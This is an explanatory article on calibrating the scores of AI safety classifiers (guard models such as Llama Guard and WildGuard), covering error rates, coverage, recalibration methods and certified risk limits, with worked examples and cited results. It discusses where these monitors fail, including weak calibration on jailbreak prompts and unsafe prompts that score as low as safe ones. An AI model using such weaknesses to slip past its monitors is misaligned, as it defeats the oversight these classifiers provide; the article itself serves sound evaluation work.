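# Post-hoc calibration of safe/unsafe decisions and its limits for risk control at high coverage

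## What a safe/unsafe classifier reports, and how calibration, coverage and risk are measured

A safety classifier is a model that sorts prompts, chatbot responses or the actions of an AI agent into safe and unsafe, so that software can act on the result without waiting for a person. Most such classifiers give each case a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the case is unsafe. These scores are often inaccurate as probabilities. For example, perhaps only 90% of the cases with a score of 0.99 are unsafe. Post-hoc calibration, or recalibration, adjusts the scores after training without changing the model. An engineer uses labelled examples to fit a map from the old scores to new ones that lie closer to the observed frequencies of unsafe cases.

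Risk control is a separate task, which aims to keep the error rate among automatically decided cases below a limit, such as 1% or 5%, while still deciding most cases. Better probabilities don't always make this easy. Recalibration can reduce the standard measure of miscalibration several-fold and still leave few or no cases that the classifier can decide within the limit. Some of the confusion comes from vocabulary, because terms like "error rate" and "risk" are used for several different quantities, and "calibration error" is used for two.

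### From text to score to decision

Many current safety classifiers, usually called guard models, are language models with extra training for this one task. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is an early example. It takes as input a list of prohibited categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's. Its first output token is "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability of that token (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*).

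A language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The usual way to turn logits into a score is to keep only the logits z of the two label tokens and renormalise (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*).

score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

Equal logits for "safe" and "unsafe" give a score of 0.5. If the logit for "safe" is 4.6 higher, the score is about 0.01. Developers calculate the score in different ways. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a guard model that answers "Yes" or "No" and, for each word, adds up the probabilities of the likeliest tokens that contain it, so that variants in spelling and capitals count too. A general-purpose model can also act as a safety judge. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six such models to choose between A, flagging the content,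 and B, leaving it, and used the renormalised probability of A as the score. Hu also asked each model to state its confidence from 1 to 10, which is coarser but works when a provider hides the token probabilities.

The system allows a case if its score is below a threshold and blocks it otherwise. It can refer doubtful cases with mid-range scores to a human reviewer if one is available. If not, it still has to act, and the cautious choice is to block. Messoudi and Mansar (2026) study this default block in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*. In their setting, any input that doesn't score low enough to pass is blocked just as plainly harmful content is, however slight the doubt.

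It is not always obvious whether a system refers uncertain prompts to a reviewer or blocks them. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) presents a prompt filter for Bangla with three classes (unsafe, safe, and safe but sensitive) and two thresholds. The filter refuses a prompt when the unsafe probability is at least 0.43. It marks the prompt for review when the most likely class has a probability of 0.55 or less, and otherwise allows it. In the tests, prompts marked for review were blocked without anyone reviewing them. The system skipped the call to the chatbot and returned a fixed refusal or clarification.

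The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer, known as the reject option, is much older than language models. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow (1970) with the version in which the designer assigns penalties to errors and refusals and minimises the expected loss. The reject option was about 60 years old when Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied it to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They also dropped the penalties because, they argued, nobody can set sensible ones in many applications, such as disengaging an autopilot. In their method, the user states an acceptable error rate, and an algorithm looks for the rule that answers as many cases as possible while staying within that rate.

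### One set of mistakes, several error rates

Take an invented example: 1,000 labelled prompts, on which a classifier gives only five distinct scores.

| Score | Prompts | Unsafe | Safe | Observed unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 | 12 | 388 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 200 | 16 | 184 | 8% |
| 0.30 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 288 | 712 | 28.8% |

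With the threshold at 0.5, the system allows the 700 prompts in the three lower levels, of which 48 are unsafe, and blocks the other 300, of which 60 are safe. Those 108 mistakes yield four rates:

- The false alarm rate is the share of safe prompts that the system blocks: 60 of 712, or 8.4%.
- The miss rate is the share of unsafe prompts that the system allows: 48 of 288, or 16.7%.
- The false omission rate is the unsafe share among the allowed prompts: 48 of 700, or 6.9%.
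- The selective risk over both labels is the share of wrong decisions among all automatic decisions: 108 of 1,000, or 10.8%.

Two of these error rates meet a 10% limit and two exceed it, so "the error rate is below 10%" is ambiguous without the denominator.

The false omission rate and the selective risk also depend on the share of prompts that are unsafe, even when the classifier stays the same. If only 5% of prompts were unsafe, the same false alarm and miss rates would reduce the unsafe share of allowed prompts from 6.9% to just under 1%. About two in three blocks would be mistakes, compared with one in five in the table.

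In Hu's results, two models with very different miss rates had similar shares of unsafe content among the items they allowed. On items split about evenly between harmful and benign, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign content and missed 8% of the harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. The unsafe share among allowed items works out to roughly 34% for Llama and 37% for OLMo. Llama's share is this high because it allows so little benign content that its few misses make up about a third of what it allows.

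*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) studies software that assesses videos of gallbladder surgery and decides whether to confirm that the surgeon has the "critical view of safety", the view of the anatomy needed before cutting. The researchers certified a limit on the share of videos with an insufficient view that were falsely confirmed. With one of their two scorers, the resulting rule gave 5.0 confirmations per 100 test videos, of which 2.3 were false. Those false confirmations were only about 3% of the insufficient videos, which made up 79 of every 100, but nearly half of all confirmations. When the researchers tried to certify the share of confirmations that were false, no threshold on either scorer passed, even with a limit of 30%.

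The share of all prompts that are both unsafe and allowed is 48 of 1,000, or 4.8%. Limiting this share is not enough, because a gate that admits nothing meets any such limit. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) points out this flaw and instead limits errors among admitted cases, the rate that matters to someone relying on an admitted case. It also requires a minimum share of admissions, so that a gate that admits nothing doesn't count as a success.

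### Calibration and its usual measure

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over groups of cases. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example that if a calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. They define a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, its predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. No finite sample can verify this for every p, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

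The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × | observed frequency in bin b − average stated probability in bin b |

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. For the 1,000 prompts, with one bin per score level and the score read as the probability of "unsafe", the terms are:

- 0.4 × |0.03 − 0.01| = 0.008
- 0.2 × |0.08 − 0.05| = 0.006
- 0.1 × |0.20 − 0.30| = 0.010
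- 0.1 × |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.030
- 0.2 × |0.90 − 0.99| = 0.018

They add up to an ECE of 0.072. On average, then, the stated probability is off by about seven percentage points.

This version of ECE uses the unsafe probability, and Messoudi and Mansar compute it with ten bins of equal width. Guo and colleagues instead defined ECE on confidence, the probability attached to the chosen label. Hu uses this definition, as do Liu and colleagues. For a binary decision, confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so it never falls below 0.5. A prompt with a score of 0.01 is labeled "safe" with a confidence of 0.99, and it shares a bin with prompts that score 0.99 and are labeled "unsafe". In the formula, the share of correct labels replaces the observed frequency.

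Both versions of ECE happen to give 0.072 for the 1,000 prompts, but they can differ. Suppose a classifier gives 100 prompts a score of 0.2, of which 10 are unsafe, and another 100 a score of 0.8, of which 70 are unsafe. The predicted probability of being unsafe is ten percentage points too high in both groups, so ECE computed on that probability is 0.10. ECE computed on confidence is zero, because all 200 predictions have a confidence of 0.8 and 160 of them (90 + 70), or 80%, are correct. Underconfidence in the "safe" predictions cancels overconfidence in the "unsafe" ones, which matters to anyone who allows prompts based on the "safe" label. ECE figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same version and similar bins, since the measure is sensitive to binning.

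Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on twelve public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for classifying prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for classifying responses, at 11.4%. They note that an ECE above 10% is usually considered poor. Several of the models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, which was higher than their accuracy justified.

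### Coverage, selective risk and ranking

Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides automatically, without referring them or blocking them by default. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. For a rule that accepts a case when its score s is at most λ, *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) writes the two as

coverage C(λ) = Pr(s ≤ λ)

selective risk R(λ) = Pr(error | s ≤ λ)

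When the system blocks everything it does not allow, an error among the accepted cases is an unsafe prompt that got through, and selective risk is the same thing as the false omission rate. Allowing the five levels of the example in turn, from the lowest score up, gives this:

| Allow scores up to | Prompts allowed | Unsafe among them | Coverage | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 | 12 | 40% | 3.0% |
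| 0.05 | 600 | 28 | 60% | 4.7% |
| 0.30 | 700 | 48 | 70% | 6.9% |
| 0.90 | 800 | 108 | 80% | 13.5% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 288 | 100% | 28.8% |

The last row applies no filter, so its risk is the unsafe share of the traffic. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, on which each threshold is one point. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point. The user can set a minimum coverage and find the lowest risk, or set a maximum risk and find the most coverage. Risk control uses the second. The maximum risk is called the risk limit, written α, and the threshold that gives the most coverage within it is the fixed-risk operating point. At α = 5%, prompts with scores up to 0.05 are allowed, which gives 60% coverage. At α = 10%, coverage rises to 70%. At α = 1%, no threshold meets the limit, because even the 400 prompts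 with the lowest scores are 3% unsafe.

Adding a human reviewer changes the curve, because the system now makes both allow and block decisions when it is confident and refers the scores in between to the reviewer. If it refers the 0.30 and 0.90 levels, it decides 800 prompts and gets 12 + 16 + 20 = 48 of them wrong. Its selective risk is 6.0% at 80% coverage, compared with 13.5% for the default-block system at the same coverage. The classifier and the prompts are the same in both calculations, but correct blocks now count as automatic decisions, and including 180 of them among the decided prompts lowers the error rate. A coverage figure is therefore nearly useless without a statement of what counts as a decided case.

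How quickly risk falls as coverage shrinks depends on how well the score ranks unsafe cases above safe ones, or how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The common summary of this ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUROC for the 1,000 prompts is high, at 0.92, but no threshold meets a 1% limit. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages the selective risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better.

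*CorrectGuard* (2026) applies these measures to guard models whose inner workings are hidden. A second model estimates how likely each of the guard's decisions is to be correct, and the system keeps the decisions with the highest estimates. With one such estimator, the system kept about 36% of Qwen3Guard's decisions at a selective risk of 10%, and 60% at a risk of 20%. A 10% error rate is lenient for most safety purposes, yet the system still had to defer almost two thirds of the decisions to meet it.

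### Development, certification and test data

All the rates so far describe one labelled sample. A guarantee about future traffic needs more than one sample, because a threshold chosen for its good results on one sample tends to do worse on new data. In the example, the threshold at 0.05 meets the 5% limit with 28 unsafe prompts among 600, but 31 would have exceeded it.

Engineers use development data to fit a recalibration map, list candidate thresholds, or pick a threshold outright. Hassan and Hossain trained their classifier on 1,664 prompts, used a single development set of 348 both to calibrate it and to choose its two thresholds, and reported results on 354 test prompts. This is ordinary practice and fairly measures the resulting filter's performance on the test prompts, but it does not put a statistical bound on the filter's error rate in use.

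A certification set is used to establish that bound. It consists of separate labelled cases that serve only to test whether a threshold meets the limit. A threshold that passes gets a certificate stating that its true selective risk is at most α. The probability that the procedure certifies a threshold whose risk exceeds α is at most δ, which the user chooses in advance, often as 5% or 10%. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, fixed every candidate threshold before examining any certification labels and did not use the test images to choose among them. If no threshold passed, the method accepted nothing, and the study recorded the error rate as undefined because a rate of zero would have made an unusable classifier look perfect.

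Test data are used last, only to measure how the chosen rule performs on cases that played no part in choosing it. For WildGuardMix, a set of prompts for testing moderation, Messoudi and Mansar used separate sets of 2,000 prompts for fitting, 849 for certification and 850 for testing. Choosing and certifying a threshold on the same data can also be valid. Geifman and El-Yaniv did both on one half of their held-out images, correcting for the number of thresholds they tried, and checked the outcome on the other half.

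Many papers, including Messoudi and Mansar's, call the certification set the "calibration set", although it need not involve recalibrating probabilities. Messoudi and Mansar warn of this double meaning in a footnote.

Researchers disagree about what matters most when the risk limit is strict and coverage has to stay high. Some prioritize accurate probabilities, because a user can then set the threshold directly from the risk limit. Others prioritize the ranking, because unsafe cases that score as low as safe ones will be accepted along with them, whatever probabilities are assigned to the scores. A third group argues that only testing the threshold on separate labelled data can justify a guarantee about errors, however good the probabilities and ranking are.

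## The case for calibrating the probability and then setting a threshold

With calibrated probabilities, an operator can calculate the threshold from the costs of review and of allowing unsafe prompts, without searching for it on labelled data. Suppose that sending a prompt to a human reviewer costs 1 unit and allowing an unsafe prompt costs 50. If a prompt is unsafe with probability p, allowing it costs 50p on average, while reviewing it costs 1, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes. Allowing is cheaper when 50p is less than 1, so the system should allow prompts with p under 0.02 and refer the rest. An uncalibrated score can't be used this way, because a score of 0.02 could correspond to almost any frequency of unsafe prompts.

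### From costs and limits to a threshold

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, prove the general rule for a system that acts on confident answers and refers the others to a person. If a wrong action costs C_e and a review costs C_r, the system should act when

confidence > 1 − C_r / C_e

With costs of 50 and 1, a "safe" decision requires confidence above 0.98, or equivalently an unsafe probability under 0.02. If confidence is calibrated, no other rule based on confidence alone has a lower expected cost than this threshold.

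Miscalibration raises the total cost in the 1,000-prompt example from the first section. The raw score is 0.01 for 400 prompts, so the system allows them and reviews the other 600. Twelve of the 400 are unsafe, which costs 600 units, and the reviews cost another 600, for a total of 1,200. The true unsafe share of the 400 is 3%, which is above the threshold of 0.02, so the system should have reviewed them too. Reviewing all 1,000 prompts would have cost 1,000 units.

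A system without reviewers needs a slightly different formula, because blocking does harm only when the prompt is safe. If we assign a loss of 1 to a wrongful block and 50 to a missed unsafe prompt, allowing has the lower expected loss when 50p < 1 − p, or p < 1/51. The threshold barely changes in this case, but it would change a lot if the two losses were similar.

Brom and Weigang advise fitting the probability first and then using the costs to set the threshold. Tuning the recalibration map to minimise cost directly would distort the probability that the threshold formula relies on. With separate steps, if reviews become twice as expensive, the threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.04 and the map stays the same. The operator can also use different thresholds for different harms. If a review costs 1 unit, the threshold is 0.002 for a category in which a miss costs 500 units and 0.2 for one in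 which it costs 5.

Summing calibrated probabilities over unlabelled traffic also gives an estimate of how many prompts are unsafe. Among the 600 lowest-scoring prompts in the example, the raw scores add up to 14 expected unsafe prompts, but 28 are unsafe. People can also read a calibrated probability directly and compare it with another model's. All of these uses concern groups of cases, and Brom and Weigang stress that calibration implies nothing about any single answer.

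A risk limit α leads to a threshold just as directly. If the probabilities are exactly calibrated and the system allows only prompts with p at or below α, the unsafe share of the allowed prompts equals their average p, which can't exceed α. Confidence thresholds work the same way. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, notes that a calibrated threshold of 0.9 can be read as an accuracy of about 90% among the answers kept, so a user can set it from a tolerance for errors. Exact calibration is a strong condition, and when it holds only approximately, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the calibration errors among the allowed prompts.

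### Four ways to fit the map

Four recalibration methods are in common use, and the procedure is much the same for all of them. An engineer runs the classifier on the development set and records each score p with its label y, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The engineer then picks a family of maps from p to a new probability q, finds the member of the family that best fits the labels, and applies it unchanged to later scores. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration usually measure the fit by the log loss:

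L = −(1/n) × Σ [ y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q) ]

For prompts with the same score, this loss is lowest when q equals the fraction that are unsafe, so minimising it moves the probabilities towards the observed frequencies.

The formulas below use the logit of a probability, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and its inverse, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For a guard model, logit(p) is the model's logit for "unsafe" minus its logit for "safe".

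**Temperature scaling** has one parameter, T, which must be positive:

q = σ( logit(p) / T )

A temperature T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence, and a T below 1 pushes scores away from it. Brom and Weigang show that the loss is convex in 1/T, so a simple numerical search can find the minimum. The search fails if the classifier gets every development case right, because the loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero. Rescaling also needs unrounded scores. Brom and Weigang could not rescale Jev, a commercial decision model that reports probabilities to only two decimal places. In roughly three out of four of its answers, one option has a probability of 1 and the rest have 0, and no temperature can change those values.

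**Platt scaling** adds a second parameter, b, which shifts all the logits by the same amount:

q = σ( a × logit(p) + b )

John Platt devised the method for support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose scores are distances from a decision boundary. Some software still applies the formula to p itself instead of logit(p). *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that the original version can't reproduce the identity map, so it distorts scores that are already calibrated. The logit version avoids this because setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves every score unchanged.

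**Beta calibration** has three parameters:

q = σ( a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c )

*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes that setting a = b gives Platt scaling on logits, and that also setting c = 0 gives temperature scaling. Letting a and b differ allows the map to correct the two ends differently. Near p = 0, the term ln(1 − p) almost vanishes, so a and c control the result, and near p = 1, b and c do. This is useful for a safety filter, which may need an accurate correction at the low end, where it allows prompts, and a different one at the high end. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, explains that the formula follows from assuming that the scores within each class have a beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1. The survey gives the formula's main drawback as its three parameters, since a badly miscalibrated classifier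 may need a more complicated shape than they can produce.

**Isotonic regression** has no fixed number of parameters. It looks for the map g that minimises

Σ (y − g(p))²

on the condition that g never decreases as p rises. The algorithm starts from the observed unsafe share at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower share than the score before it, the algorithm merges the two groups and gives both the pooled share, and it continues until the shares never fall. For example, if 8 of 100 prompts at 0.05 were unsafe but only 4 of 100 at 0.10, both scores would map to 6%.

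This flexibility can make isotonic regression unstable or cause it to overfit when the development set is small, as *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) and *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (2026) both warn. The problem is especially serious for the lowest scores. If the 50 lowest-scoring development prompts all happen to be safe, isotonic regression maps their scores to exactly 0. Yet even if the true unsafe share among such prompts were almost 6%, all 50 would be safe one time in twenty. Isotonic regression also merges scores, which leaves fewer places to put a threshold. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from about 20 to about 5.

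*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods and many others in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. It ranked the methods by the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, because ECE favours methods that sort scores into bins. For two-class problems, the best methods on average were Platt scaling on logits, beta calibration and a variant of Platt scaling with a squared term. Standard isotonic regression did worse than a smoothed version. The benefit depended heavily on the original classifier. Recalibration clearly helped image models, but no method consistently improved the original scores of classical models for tabular data. The benchmark did not include language models, so its ranking is only a rough guide for guard models.

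Here are the four maps fitted to the 1,000 example prompts. The last row gives the ECE of the unsafe probability on the same prompts.

| Raw score | Observed unsafe share | Temperature | Platt | Beta | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 8% |
| 0.30 | 20% | 37.0% | 21.8% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 60% | 80.0% | 63.9% | 62.0% | 60% |
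| 0.99 | 90% | 94.8% | 88.3% | 89.5% | 90% |
| ECE | 0.072 before fitting | 0.066 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0 |

The best temperature, about 1.6, hardly helps because it pulls the score of 0.30 up towards 0.5, when the observed share is only 20%. Platt scaling, with a = 0.61 and b = −0.76, cuts ECE more than sixfold because b can lower all the scores together. Isotonic regression reaches an ECE of zero on the development set because it copies the observed shares, which already rise with the score, but its ECE would not stay at zero on new prompts.

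### What a temperature cannot correct

Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5. It divides the score's logit by a positive temperature, which preserves the logit's sign, and the logit is positive for scores above 0.5, zero at 0.5, and negative below it. A system that blocks at 0.5 therefore makes the same decisions before and after the correction, which engineers often count as an advantage.

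It is a serious limitation for a model that is wrong more often than it is right. Shen derives the smallest ECE that such a model can reach. Suppose that every prediction has a confidence above 0.5 and the model's accuracy is below 0.5. ECE adds up the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy across the bins. If the gaps kept their signs, some might cancel, so the sum of the absolute gaps is at least as large as the overall gap:

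ECE ≥ average confidence − accuracy

After temperature scaling, every confidence is still above 0.5, and so is the average. It follows that

ECE > 0.5 − accuracy

for every temperature. A model with an accuracy of 25%, for instance, can't get below an ECE of 0.25.

Shen tested this on eleven small open models, which answered multiple-choice questions from two datasets and stated their confidence as a number up to 100. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, the search for the best temperature reached its maximum of 100. A temperature that high lowers nearly every confidence to just above 0.5, and ECE ended up close to the floor. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B had an accuracy of 22.4% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its floor was 0.276 and its ECE after scaling was 0.283.

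Platt scaling has no such floor, because b can move a score across 0.5. Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly. Its ECE was 0.687 before calibration, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. The drawback is that Platt scaling can change decisions at a fixed cut-off of 0.5. With the Platt parameters fitted to the example, a raw score of about 0.78 maps to 0.5, so a prompt with a raw score of 0.7 would go from blocked to allowed.

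Accuracy below one half is common on multiple-choice questions because they have several wrong answers. It seems less likely in a safe/unsafe decision, but a model that flags too much can fall below one half when unsafe content is rare. For example, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign content in Hu's tests. If only 5% of the traffic were harmful and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would be right about 19% of the time, and no temperature could bring its ECE below about 0.31.

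### Results for guard models and general-purpose models

The two main studies of recalibration for safety classifiers reached quite different results, largely because they fitted temperatures on different kinds of data. In the earlier study, Liu and colleagues (2024; ICLR 2025) used twelve datasets, many of which had no labelled examples to spare for fitting. They therefore fitted one temperature for each guard model on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many safe ones resembling unsafe ones, and reused it on all the other datasets.

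The gains from temperature scaling were small. For classifying prompts, average ECE fell from 28.5% to 26.3% for the original Llama Guard and from 14.4% to 14.0% for WildGuard, and it stayed at 16.1% for Llama Guard 3. Temperature scaling helped more with chatbot responses, where Llama Guard's ECE fell from 22.7% to 19.4%. MD-Judge had been the best calibrated model on responses, but its ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

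Liu and colleagues then tested whether better-matched data would help. They fitted new temperatures for three versions of Llama Guard on just 100 examples from the training split of WildGuardMix and measured ECE on the test split.

| Model | Task | Before | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Prompts | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
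| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard | Responses | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Responses | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

Matched data reduced the error in every row, but most of it remained. One possible reason is that the search capped the temperature at 5, which may have been too low for some models. Another is that guard models often favour one label, which a temperature can't correct. Liu and colleagues also tried to correct this bias with contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It runs the model on an input with no content, such as a single space, and divides later predictions by the resulting label probabilities. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guard models tested, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

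Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, were harder still. On a set of them, temperature scaling reduced the average ECE for classifying prompts only from 54.0% to 52.1%. WildGuard classified these prompts well but still had an ECE of 34.9%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe prompts it caught with the share of its flags that were right, was 92.8%.

Safety-Flag, a benchmark Hu released in July 2026, gives recalibration much better conditions. It combines seven public datasets that cover harmful chatbot responses, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, immoral actions, jailbreaks, toxic dialogue and hateful statements about groups. Each contributes 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful. Six open general-purpose models judged all the items, averaging 94% confidence and 74% accuracy.

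Hu pooled the items, fitted one temperature per model on a random half and measured ECE on the other half. The table gives averages over 20 random splits. Its last three columns come from a separate test in which each model decided only its most confident items and referred the others to a reviewer.

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction | Error rate, all items decided | Error rate, 80% decided | Error rate, 50% decided |
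|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 3.5× | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 5.0× | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 4.1× | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 6.0× | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 2.8× | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 3.2× | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

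Fitting one parameter per model on about 700 items cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, and five of the six models ended with an ECE of about 0.05 or below. Hu also ran four dedicated guard models without recalibrating them, and their average ECEs ranged from 0.076 to 0.178 on six of the seven datasets. These results are good evidence that much of the overconfidence of general-purpose models is an error of scale that a small development set can correct, at least for items from the same sources.

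The fitted temperatures also show that copying a threshold from one model's raw scores to another's is unsafe, because the same raw score can correspond to very different rescaled probabilities. A raw confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.85 for OLMo and 0.62 for Llama. The cost-based threshold of 0.02, if applied to raw scores, would correspond to a rescaled probability of 0.19 for OLMo and 0.39 for Llama. A rescaled probability of 0.02 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.00003 for OLMo and below 10⁻¹⁵ for Llama. These figures apply to a test set in which half of the items are harmful, and a single temperature may be inaccurate for scores this extreme.

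The decisions and error rates in the table are the same with or without temperature scaling. The flags don't change because no score crosses 0.5, and the same items go to the reviewer because scaling doesn't change their order of confidence. Referring the least confident half reduced errors for every model, by 7 to 14 percentage points compared with referring items at random. OLMo gained the least, although its ECE before scaling was one of the two lowest.

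Hu also compared confidence signals. For all six models, the confidence they stated on a scale from 1 to 10 had a lower ECE than their token probabilities (0.040 versus 0.127 for OLMo, for example). But the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better in all six. This favours token probabilities for someone who intends to recalibrate anyway, since a temperature can correct their scale.

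### The same limit on raw and recalibrated scores

The effect of calibration on a risk limit is clearest in the 1,000 example prompts, where the true shares are known. Suppose the system blocks by default and allows every prompt that scores at or below the limit. The table compares the raw score with an exactly recalibrated one, in which 0.01 becomes 0.03, 0.05 becomes 0.08, and so on. The last column shows the most that any threshold could allow within the limit.

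| Limit on unsafe share | Raw score as threshold | Exactly recalibrated score as threshold | Most coverage within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 allowed, 3.0% unsafe | None allowed | None |
| 5% | 600 allowed, 4.7% unsafe | 400 allowed, 3.0% unsafe | 600 allowed, 4.7% unsafe |
| 10% | 600 allowed, 4.7% unsafe | 600 allowed, 4.7% unsafe | 700 allowed, 6.9% unsafe |

At a limit of 1%, the raw score gives the operator 40% coverage, but 3% of the allowed prompts are unsafe. The operator cannot see this from the scores, because all 400 allowed prompts have a stated probability of exactly 1%. After recalibration the lowest probability is 3%, so the system allows nothing and coverage falls to zero. Calibration is valuable here because it shows the operator that the system was already breaking the limit at 40% coverage.

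At 5%, the raw score allows 600 prompts and the recalibrated score allows 400. The raw score stays within the limit only by luck. Of the prompts with a raw score of 0.05, 8% are unsafe, but the 400 prompts below them are safer and bring the average down to 4.7%. Recalibration raises the score of the 0.05 group to 8%, which excludes it. This leaves part of the limit unused, since 5% of 400 prompts would permit 20 unsafe ones and there are only 12.

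The unused part comes from the choice of cut-off and can be recovered using calibrated probabilities. The operator can admit prompts in increasing order of probability and stop before their average probability exceeds the limit, rather than when a single prompt's probability does. At a limit of 5%, the system allows 600 of the example prompts, the most that any threshold can allow within that limit. Once the probabilities are accurate, this needs no further labels.

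The probabilities need to be accurate for prompts near the threshold. Temperature scaling put the lowest group at 5.2%, so a 5% threshold would block all 1,000 prompts, although 400 of them qualify to be allowed. Platt scaling and beta calibration both give the correct decisions at 5%. At a 3% threshold, Platt scaling would allow the lowest group because it puts that group at 2.8%, while beta calibration puts it at 3.3% and would block it.

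There are also good reasons to keep the stricter cut-off. The 200 prompts at 8% may well share a topic or a type of user, and an average can conceal the higher risk in that group. A cut-off of 0.05 also minimizes total cost if a missed unsafe prompt costs 20 times as much as a review. Allowing the 200 prompts would then cost as much as 320 reviews, because 16 of them are unsafe, while referring them would require only 200 reviews. An operator who has reviewers and cares about total cost should refer these prompts, even though a 5% limit on the average would allow them.

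## The case that ranking, and not calibration, limits coverage

Recalibration changes the probabilities assigned to cases but usually keeps the cases in the same order, and the order determines which cases a threshold can accept. So if no threshold on the raw score meets a 1% limit, usually none on the recalibrated score will either. People who hold this view work on finding a score that better separates safe from unsafe cases, and treat calibration as a way to label thresholds.

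### Why a strictly increasing map leaves the choices unchanged

A map is strictly increasing if a higher input always gives a higher output. Temperature scaling always has this property, and Platt scaling has it whenever the fitted slope a is positive. Suppose a system accepts cases with a score s at or below a threshold λ, and let g be a strictly increasing map. Then

s ≤ λ exactly when g(s) ≤ g(λ)

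so the threshold g(λ) on the new scores accepts the same cases as λ did on the old ones. The reverse also holds. Any threshold on the new scores accepts every case up to some point in the order and none beyond it, and a threshold on the old scores can stop at the same point. Coverage and selective risk depend only on which cases the system accepts, so both scores offer the same pairs of coverage and risk. Shen proves this for confidence thresholds and notes that AUROC doesn't change either.

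In the 1,000-prompt example, exact recalibration cuts ECE from 0.072 to zero, but the five operating points stay where they were.

| Threshold on raw score | Threshold on recalibrated score | Coverage | Unsafe share of allowed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 40% | 3.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 60% | 4.7% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 70% | 6.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 80% | 13.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 100% | 28.8% |

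An operator who keeps the threshold at 0.01 after recalibration loses all coverage, as in the previous section, but only because that threshold now corresponds to a different point on the same curve.

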